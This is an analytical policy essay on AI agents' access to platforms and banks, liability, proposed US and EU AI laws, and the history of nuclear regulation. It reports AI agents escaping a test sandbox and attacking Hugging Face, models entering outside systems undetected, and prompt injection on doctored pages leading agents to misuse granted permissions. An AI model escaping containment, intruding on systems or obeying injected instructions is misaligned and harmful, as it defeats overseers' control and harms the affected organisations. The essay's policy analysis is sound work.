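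Several of the firms that refuse outside agents are promoting their own. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to where it earns more. Delta has a trial version of an assistant called Concierge for members of its loyalty programme, and Amazon has Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

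The actions a firm still allows give some indication of its main motive. JPMorgan and Citi let agents read balances but forbid them to pay, as a bank that feared unauthorised payments would. If they cared only about cheap deposits, they would have reason to stop the reading too, because an agent that can see idle money can tell its owner to move it. Fraud and liability therefore seem to explain much of these two banks' policy. However, JPMorgan has also moved to charge Plaid and similar companies for customers' data, which would make reading more expensive.

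Amazon's block is harder to explain by payment fraud alone, because it also keeps out agents that only browse. Its complaint about lost personalisation concerns how it sells things and has little to do with password security. Smart Cash suggests that JPMorgan considers it safe enough for software to move a customer's money, at least when the bank controls the software.

A better test of a firm's security argument would be whether it accepts an agent that identifies itself, asks the customer to approve each payment and comes with a guarantee against losses. A firm that refused such an agent would have trouble justifying the refusal on security grounds.

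### When refusal pays

A simple calculation shows why a leading shop might refuse agents while its rivals welcome them. The numbers are invented. Suppose a shop earns $4 from an ordinary order, of which $1.50 comes from advertisements shown to the customer. An agent ignores the advertisements, so its order brings in only $2.50. If agents want to place 100 orders and the shop admits them, it earns $250. If it refuses, some of the customers will place the order themselves and others will go elsewhere. When x orders go elsewhere, the shop earns 4(100 − x), so admitting agents pays only if

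250 > 4(100 − x)

which means that x must be more than 37.5. If fraud and disputes cost the shop another 50 cents for each agent's order, x must be more than 50.

A shop that people use out of habit might lose only ten or twenty of these orders, so it does better by refusing agents. A smaller rival might never have had those customers, in which case nearly every order from an agent is a gain. This fits what happened in 2026. Most AI-assisted purchases in the PYMNTS survey still went through Amazon, and TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* predicts that the block will have little effect on Amazon's sales, because few people yet buy through agents. Muse works at Walmart, Best Buy and Wayfair, which would all like to win customers from Amazon.

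The argument that the spread of agents is unstoppable rests on competition between the firms that supply them. It leaves out the sites that agents visit, which have their own profits to protect, and the largest sites currently have the most to lose by opening up. If millions of people came to rely on agents and stopped using shops that refused them, Amazon might have to let agents in. Banks can wait longer, because changing banks is much more trouble than changing shops.

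### Deals and approved interfaces

Amazon's refusal affects which agents can shop where, but it doesn't keep agents out of shopping. Meta has made deals that let its assistant shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, according to the columnist Steve Dempsey in The Journal, an Irish news site. Google has been recruiting companies such as Shopify, Etsy and Wayfair to its Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared method for agents to deal with shops.

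In October the software company Sierra, with Meta, Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, presented the Personal Agent Protocol. It is meant to define how an agent identifies itself, what permissions it can have and how it carries out each action. According to Volný, the 35 companies involved include Bank of America and Wells Fargo, both of which were restricting agents that month. The two banks seem willing to deal with agents if they can help write the terms. But adopting a protocol doesn't commit a firm to admitting every agent that follows it.

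Dempsey fears that these arrangements will split up shopping as streaming services split up films, with each agent limited to the shops its maker has signed up. A traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon would get the cheapest one among the participating airlines, perhaps without knowing that others exist. Lawyers and AI specialists told The Daily Upside that shops could also admit agents and then adjust their prices to counter the bargain-hunting. Nearly everyone could have an agent under such arrangements, but those agents could still be much less useful than ones that could go anywhere.

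### A duty to admit agents

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants the law to make the largest sites admit outside agents. On 29 June he published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would cover online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Each platform would have to maintain an interface through which customers could use an agent of their choice, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An Amazon customer could then send an independent agent to shop there, though smaller shops could still refuse them.

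The draft calls these agents custodial user agents. A user must expressly authorise one for a limited range of tasks, and can withdraw the permission. Its provider must register it with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, protect the user's data, and keep records of the agent's actions and let the user see them. The agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or hand its authority to another agent without permission. The same duties apply to a platform's own assistant, so Amazon would have to make Alexa serve the shopper's interests ahead of Amazon's.

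The United States has forced companies to open their systems before. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled in the Carterfone case that telephone companies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network, and a 1996 law let people keep their telephone number when they changed company. Goodman credits these measures with bringing competition to telecommunications. More recently, Congress did not adopt Warner's 2019 proposal to open up social media, and the European Union has struggled to enforce similar requirements in its Digital Markets Act against Meta and Apple. A platform can technically comply by offering an interface that is slow, awkward or missing the functions people want.

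The draft law is also poorly suited to software such as OpenClaw. Someone who assembles an agent at home from free parts has no company behind it to register the agent or answer for it. Unless individuals could register their own agents cheaply, the law might give agents from Meta and OpenAI access to Amazon but still exclude those built by hobbyists.

### Agents that work for their users

That would worry Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, and his colleagues Kolt and Lazar, because Meta is a platform company too. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that stands between buyers and sellers, or hopes to, and it serves that company's business interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client. It could run on the user's hardware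 or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what it does.

They expect platform agents to prevail by default. Platform companies already have the users and the data, they need a return on the billions they have invested in AI, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Their agents could then steer purchases towards advertisers or business partners, and customers who no longer did their own research would be less likely to notice. Customers would also find it harder to change agents than to leave a website, because an agent that has spent years learning someone's habits gives better service than a new one.

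An advocate, by contrast, could watch for signs that a platform was exploiting the user, then switch to a better one or deal directly with the seller. It could also fetch what the user wanted from a site without the advertising and tracking. Kapoor and colleagues want wide public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

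The events of 2026 make the last of these look especially important. Meta can offer Walmart millions of potential shoppers in return for access, but a person running an advocate at home has nothing to offer. If sites admit only the agents they have made deals with, the agents that best serve their users' interests may have access to the fewest shops. This proposal also has a drawback for shops, because an advocate that strips out advertising uses a service without contributing to the revenue that pays for it. A site that had to admit advocates would probably charge for access or raise its prices.

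### The security objection

A bank can currently turn away any agent without proving that it is dangerous. A duty to admit agents would weaken this defence, and neither registration nor certification could fully replace it. An agent that was safe when tested can still be manipulated by prompt injection on a doctored page into misusing permissions its owner granted. Goodman says that keeping agents faithful and checking that they remain so is a very hard technical problem, and doubts that even cooperative providers can fully control them.

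A flaw that many agents share is worse than occasional mistakes. Suppose agents make ten million payments a month, and one in 100,000 wrongly sends $2,000. The losses come to $200,000 a month, which insurance could easily cover. Now suppose a million people use the same agent, and a malicious message fools 1% of their agents in one afternoon. At $2,000 each, the losses are $20 million before anyone has time to react. Dimon's warning about thousands of rogue agents makes more sense as a worry about the second kind of loss.

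The main argument against refusing agents is that it doesn't keep them out, because some customers already give them their passwords. An approved interface would replace the password, which gives full access to the account, with a permission that identifies the agent, covers certain tasks and can be withdrawn. It could also cap payments. With a limit of $100 per agent per day, 10,000 agents could spend at most $1 million in a day. Banks already accept much the same reasoning when they let agents read balances through Plaid.

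Dempsey asks why people who may hire an accountant or a mortgage broker shouldn't be able to instruct software to do the same work. One good reason is that an agent may obey a stranger's instructions in the client's messages, which an accountant wouldn't do. That justifies limiting what an agent can do without asking, but it hardly justifies keeping a supervised agent from comparing mortgages. The reply to the security objection is convincing for reading and for small payments that a bank can reverse. It is much weaker for large transfers that nobody can undo, where a human's approval still seems worth the delay.

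Goldman sees a similar conflict in the Perplexity case. He writes that server operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors, but will also claim more of it than they need. A law could require platforms to admit agents and let them refuse one only for specific reasons a regulator could check, such as evidence of fraud. Somebody would still have to pay when an admitted agent caused harm. Warner's draft would give certified agents the benefit of the doubt in legal actions against their providers, unless the other side could show that they had broken their duties. This would encourage providers to seek certification, but could also make it harder for customers to recover money from a provider whose agent lost it.

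## The case for legal limits, and the bills of 2026

Warner's draft would open the largest platforms to agents, but most of the other AI bills members of Congress wrote in 2026 would let the government restrict advanced systems or set rules for the companies that run them. The first argument for such laws is that an agent's mistakes may harm people who never chose to use one.

### When courts cannot make companies pay

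In the two-firm game, high enough liability kept both travel sites from connecting. If courts could reliably impose liability on that scale, there would be less need for other rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained why they often can't. Victims may not know whom to sue, and a company that causes enormous damage may not have the money to pay for it.

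Agents raise both problems. None of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in the spring had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them. A company may also be unable to pay for the damage its agents cause. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion runs agents that have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A safety rule or compulsory insurance would take effect before the damage happened.

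Shavell also gave reasons to prefer liability. A company usually knows more about its own risks than an official does, and liability leads to legal costs only after somebody suffers harm. External costs alone therefore don't justify regulating everything an agent does. For example, a hotel that loses money on an agent's mistaken booking can usually find the traveller and charge a fee.

### Copies that fail together

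Banks already have reason to fear a flaw that many agents share, even if it causes no more bad payments, on average, than separate mistakes would. Suppose 10,000 customers of a bank use agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of making a bad payment on a given day. If the errors are independent, the bank sees about 100 bad payments a day and almost never more than 140. If all the agents share one flaw and the same event triggers it in all of them, the bank might see no bad payments for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a team that can reverse 200 payments a day could keep up with the independent errors and would fall far behind when the shared flaw was triggered.

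Real agents fall between these extremes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that copies of the same model can go wrong together, but they could also message each other, so the shared model may not have been the only cause.

A customer who picks the most popular agent has no reason to consider how much this adds to everyone's exposure. This is another externality, but it doesn't necessarily require a ban. Developers could reduce the risk by sending each update to 1% of their users before the rest.

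### What a delay is worth

A refund can undo a mistaken shoe purchase, but nobody can make a stolen medical record secret again. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, waiting can be the better choice even if going ahead looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a water company is deciding whether to let agents operate its valves. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agents are worth 10 a year for ten years if they are safe, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that they are unsafe and cause a permanent loss of 500.

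| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Connect now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then connect | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31 |
| Wait a year, find out for certain, connect only if safe | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |

A year of testing would usually fall between the last two rows. If the tests have a probability q of detecting a real danger and never flag a safe system as dangerous, waiting is worth 31 + 50q, which is better than connecting now if q is above 0.18. But if the company could repair the damage at a cost of 20, connecting now would be worth 88, and waiting would not be justified however much the tests revealed.

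A delay therefore helps only if somebody uses the time. A law that stopped companies from connecting agents but funded no research could leave everyone with the 31. Some faults also appear only in real use, as the laboratories found with live websites, so a small trial on a few valves might teach the company more than a year without any agents.

### Two arguments for going further

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) while working at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked. They rank systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model processes text and does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between paths in the program, calls tools and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set by a person.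 Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. They conclude that nobody should build systems at the highest level, but they would keep agents that leave people some control.

They recall that in 1980 American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People checked the report against other warning systems and recognised the mistake, but a machine with authority to retaliate might not have.

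The missile case is convincing because an error would have been catastrophic and permanent, but few uses of an agent are like that. Risk rises with autonomy, but the benefits may rise too, so the highest level could still be worth having. A ban would also be hard to apply to software such as OpenClaw, whose autonomy depends partly on settings that each user chooses at home.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models, and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. They propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would suggest theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

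Such a system could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent sent a payment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the payment if the estimate exceeded some limit. The limit would have to reflect how often agents act, because even with a limit of 1 in 10,000, a million payments just below it could include about 100 harmful ones.

Bengio and colleagues offer a research plan and have not yet shown that their system could match the best agents. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, which is roughly what scaffolding does. Even a safer design would therefore need some control over who could use it and how. Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools is less of a problem for the guardrail, because a bank could require one even if customers found it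 inconvenient.

### Law in force and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't mention AI agents, but parts of it apply to them. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its supplier must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

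Other duties apply only to AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or judging who gets credit. These systems must keep logs and let a person intervene or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An agent that screens job applicants will face these stricter duties, while one that books flights generally won't, even if it has access to a credit card and passwords. The Act sorts systems by purpose, but an agent's danger also depends on what it can access. General-purpose agents are hard to classify this way because a customer can change their purpose with one sentence. A firm that tells its travel-booking agent to rank job applicants may take on a provider's legal duties without realising it.

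Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act is poorly suited to agents that fail partway through a task or that people deliberately misuse, and that it does little about unequal access to the benefits of agents. Much of their criticism concerns enforcement: the division of responsibility between authorities, the reliance on industry to regulate itself, and the resources available to governments. When an agent books the wrong flight, the fault may lie partly in one company's model, partly in the software another company built around it, and partly in a web page that a third party doctored. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the systems that other companies build with them, so there may be no regulator that sees the whole failure.

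A California law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Most other American policy on advanced models consisted of voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

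A promise of this kind can still be useful, because an outside auditor may find a real fault and a company that publicly breaks its word will have to explain why. But a company can withdraw the promise when it becomes expensive. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

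### Four bills

The four main proposals to restrict or police AI systems were still bills at the beginning of December. A bill becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before 3 January will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again.

| Bill | Whom it covers | What it does about connection | Penalties | Status after the elections |
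|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies that sell access to a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | After an incident, lets Homeland Security order a company to cut off users or shut the system down | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations involving an emergency order | In a House committee; its sponsor wants it passed by 3 January |
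| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for the largest | Lets the Commerce Department restrict a model or particular channels of access to it before harm occurs | Up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million for defying an order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and their contractors; voluntary for most others | Sets standards for finding, identifying and cutting off agents on a network | Its sponsors describe none | Introduced in September; lapses unless passed |
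| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Anyone developing superintelligence, and developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations | Lets a new department order a system disconnected from the internet | Up to 20 years in prison; companies can lose their authorisation and assets | In committee in both chambers |

The two bills that create emergency powers differ most in when the government could act. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order to a company only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to court.

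The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk of catastrophe before anything had gone wrong. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the latest facts. The Secretary could also restrict how a model connects instead of shutting it down. For example, an order could let a laboratory keep training an agent with an offline copy of the web but forbid live internet access until the laboratory improved its monitoring.

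Neither power would do much about open-weight models that people had already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not bind someone with no connection to the developer who was running an old copy at home.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would help the owners of the computers that agents enter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write guidance on keeping an inventory of agents, checking who built them, monitoring what they do and revoking their access. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that NIST would have a year to write it. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts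 to meet them. Because the government buys so much software, suppliers might build the same controls into the products they sell to everyone else.

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, lists Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox as supporters of the bill. All three sell security or internet services that could benefit from it. They may still be right that an organisation can't control agents it doesn't know about. Warner's draft would address part of the same problem by requiring agents to make their authorisation clear to the sites they visit, according to *AI AGENT Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Warner.

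A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard. Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the department could also disconnect a dangerous system, which is the most direct reference to internet access in any of the four proposals.

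### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four more. With every member voting, they would be 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models, so the superintelligence ban has very little chance of becoming law while Trump is president, even if the House passes it.

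The AI Kill Switch Act has better prospects. On 18 November House Democrats elected its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, to their fourth-highest post, which he takes up in January. Its Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Lieu argues that Congress can pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would still have to get out of committee and through both chambers in about a month.

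The FRONTIER Act began with the broadest support, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors now disagree about state law. The original bill would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its lead Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. The lead Republican, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she might proceed without him. She could then lose the Republican votes she would need in the Senate.

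### Would they have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to the attack. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. As Broadband Breakfast points out, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

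The condition that the system be offered to others is probably the smaller obstacle. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI blamed two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. OpenAI described only the more capable one as pre-release, so Sol might have met the condition.

The exclusion for tests is more serious. The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out of that environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle the question by amending the bill so that the exclusion ends as soon as a test affects an outsider's computers.

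But the bill probably wouldn't have changed much in July. It would require companies to be able to switch off their systems, and OpenAI could already stop its own agents but was slow to realise that it needed to. The bill's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, whereas OpenAI made its announcement the day after it traced the attack.

The FRONTIER Act would have been more useful. It requires a developer to report any loss of control of a model, with no exception for tests, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI met that deadline anyway, unless the early signals it missed had already given it good reason to believe this. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in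 damage.

The bill's inspection rules might have helped most. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation and give it access to their staff, records and systems, including those for internal use. Before OpenAI removed the models' safeguards, an inspector might have asked how the company knew that its sandbox would contain them. Of the four bills, this one offers the best chance of preventing such a breach, though an inspector could easily have missed the flaw that OpenAI missed.

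The Stop Rogue AI Act might have helped Hugging Face notice unfamiliar agents sooner, if the company had chosen to follow the Act's standards. An inventory of agents works best for those that employees and suppliers install openly. Intruding agents wouldn't be registered, so the company would have had to rely on monitoring for unusual behaviour.

If the superintelligence bill's pause had begun early enough, it would have prevented OpenAI from training the more capable model. If the pause had begun after training ended, its effect is less clear, because testing a finished model inside a laboratory may not count as modifying or deploying it. The new department could have ordered both models off the internet, but only if it had known they were dangerous.

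European law has a similar gap. The AI Act generally does not cover testing before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned to keep its test in a sandbox, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents' escape made it a real-world test.

### Foreign competition and lost benefits

A common objection is that American limits would hand the lead to China or another rival. This objection is strongest against the proposed pause, which has no fixed end and depends on how quickly a new department can hire people. A rival could make a lot of progress in that time. Sanders and Casar answer in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States should seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But other countries might refuse or cheat, and the American pause would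 take effect without their agreement.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model. It is also weak against rules about access. If American law required a person to approve large bank transfers, the rule would apply at the bank, so a Chinese agent would gain no advantage over an American one. The United States also has some influence over other countries' policies. At a G20 meeting in September, Sabin reports, US officials urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI, though they could have asked for common limits instead.

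Restraint also harms people whom connected agents would have helped, for example by finding a patient an earlier appointment or catching a fraudulent payment. Shutting down a system could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on it. Lieu's bill would have officials consider that danger when they write the rules, along with milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is sensible in principle, but nobody can reliably estimate either for a new model.

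Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act claim its benefits would outweigh its costs. Companies able to stop their own agents would release products sooner and could sell them for riskier work, according to a statement of support published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A hospital, for example, may well prefer an agent it can stop. But if customers want that feature, developers already have a commercial reason to provide it, and the law would matter mainly for preventing harm to people who aren't customers.

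### Definitions and the advantage of large firms

Much of the bills' language is vague enough for opponents to criticize. In their summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. The House bill sets a higher bar, according to The Standard, because a system must surpass human abilities across most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. But a developer may not know that a model meets either definition until after training it, which makes both definitions a poor basis for a prison sentence. The bill requires recklessness for some of its criminal penalties, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

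The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if it does little or no harm. Read literally, this covers an AI travel agent that books a more expensive hotel because of a doctored web page. A company could have to report thousands of such cases, and a dangerous one would be easy to overlook among them.

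Legislators can fix much of this. Courts have long applied flexible standards such as "reasonable care", and a regulator can publish examples as it learns. Vagueness also does less harm in a rule that requires a report than in one that carries a prison sentence. The bills' thresholds for computing power and revenue are precise, but they are based on the size of the model or company rather than on what the agent can access, so a small open-weight model with a bank password would fall below all of them.

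Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4% of it, while a company with $50 million spends 40%. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds on the ground that they spare smaller innovators, which is largely true. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, though anyone who trains a big enough model would have to report incidents.

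The superintelligence bill is more open to this criticism. A company already selling an advanced model could apparently continue to do so during the pause, while a newcomer with a finished but unreleased model would have to wait. The established companies would have the market to themselves until the new department finished writing its rules.

### Resilience instead of bans

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, opposes keeping dangerous technology in a few trusted hands. It favours resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever the source. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. A restriction on models fails once somebody leaks one or an open-weight rival catches up, and people who relied on the restriction may have neglected their other defences. No law aimed at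 a few large laboratories would remove OpenClaw from people's computers, which supports the paper's argument.

Resilience works poorly against irreversible harm because it relies on letting small failures happen and learning from them. That is reasonable for mistaken purchases but not for the water company that stands to lose 500. Defenders also need to know that something has gone wrong. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know, and a less scrupulous company might never have told them, so the law has to require disclosure.

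Narayanan and Kapoor support some legal limits. They favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, which would fit well with much of the FRONTIER Act, and the Stop Rogue AI Act closely matches what they recommend. They differ from Sanders or Bengio mainly over how likely an unrecoverable disaster is. People who think it very unlikely will expect a pause to sacrifice years of benefits and help established companies, while people who put the chance at 1 in 10 will think the delay worthwhile, provided that researchers use the time.

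## Nuclear power and other technologies that were held back

The strictest of the American bills assume that a country can hold back a technology that many firms want to use. Several countries have done this with civil nuclear power, probably the best-documented case. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to learn when concern for other people can outweigh a large incentive. The project covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of harms that wouldn't have affected them directly. It therefore excludes companies that drop unprofitable products.

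### Cheap reactors, then expensive ones

The first reactor to supply an electricity grid did so in 1954. For the next decade or so, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, which is common with new technologies. Economists often describe the pattern with a power law,

C = ax^b

where C is the cost of a unit of capacity, x is the total capacity built so far, a is a constant, and b is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^b. The learning rate is the resulting fall, 1 − 2^b.

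*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries that had built 58% of the world's power reactors. In the United States, construction costs fell 23% with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity until the late 1960s, then rose 94% with each doubling. In most of the other countries, costs began rising two to four years later and rose less steeply. The number of reactors started each year worldwide kept growing for a while, but peaked in 1976.

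If the early trend had lasted, Lang estimates, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881. With faster building as well, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths. These figures assume that a trend from the 1950s and 1960s would have continued for another 45 years, and critics doubt that the early trend means much. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticise the data that Lang used. They point out that the earliest reactors were demonstration plants, some with a capacity of only tens of megawatts, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant. Between 1964 and 1967, American utilities then bought some reactors under turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer delivers a finished plant for an agreed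 price. A manufacturer that wants to establish itself in a new market may agree to a price below its costs, so some of the low prices may not have reflected what the reactors cost to build.

### How much of the increase regulators caused

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight. The group's longer case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, by Liu, He and colleagues (2025), also puts the increase at about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but attributes it to rising wages, more expensive materials and a lack of standard designs as well as stricter rules.

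One direct estimate of the regulators' share is much lower. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study which found that new regulation added 176% to the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, multiplying it by 2.76. If the total increase was ninefold, other factors multiplied the cost by about 3.3. The comparison is rough because the study stops in the mid-1970s and regulators kept adding rules. They had issued 21 guides to acceptable design and construction by 1971 and 143 by 1978.

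Many rules changed during construction, so crews had to tear out finished sections and wait for new drawings. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small adjustment to stop two parts from colliding needed an engineer's evaluation, a drawing and formal approval. There were thousands of these adjustments, and each took days or weeks. But some rules corrected serious omissions. Designers hadn't considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault.

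*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, it attributed about 30% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Another 30% came from research and design changes, which had several aims, including safety. The rest came mostly from falling productivity. In one survey, workers blamed more than a quarter of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools, which is hard to attribute to regulation.

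The Institute for Progress applies the 30% figure to whole plants, but the direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's total. The figure may also understate the effect of regulation, since constant rule changes can damage morale and planning in ways less obviously regulatory than inspections. Oversight probably more than doubled the cost of an American reactor and may have raised it much further, but these studies don't show that it caused the entire tenfold rise.

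### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that costs and building times rose sharply for plants then under construction, with exceptions such as St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200.

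These construction costs leave out interest, which makes delay even more expensive. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, the builder spends the money evenly over the construction period, and the interest rate is 8%. The total cost at opening is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve.

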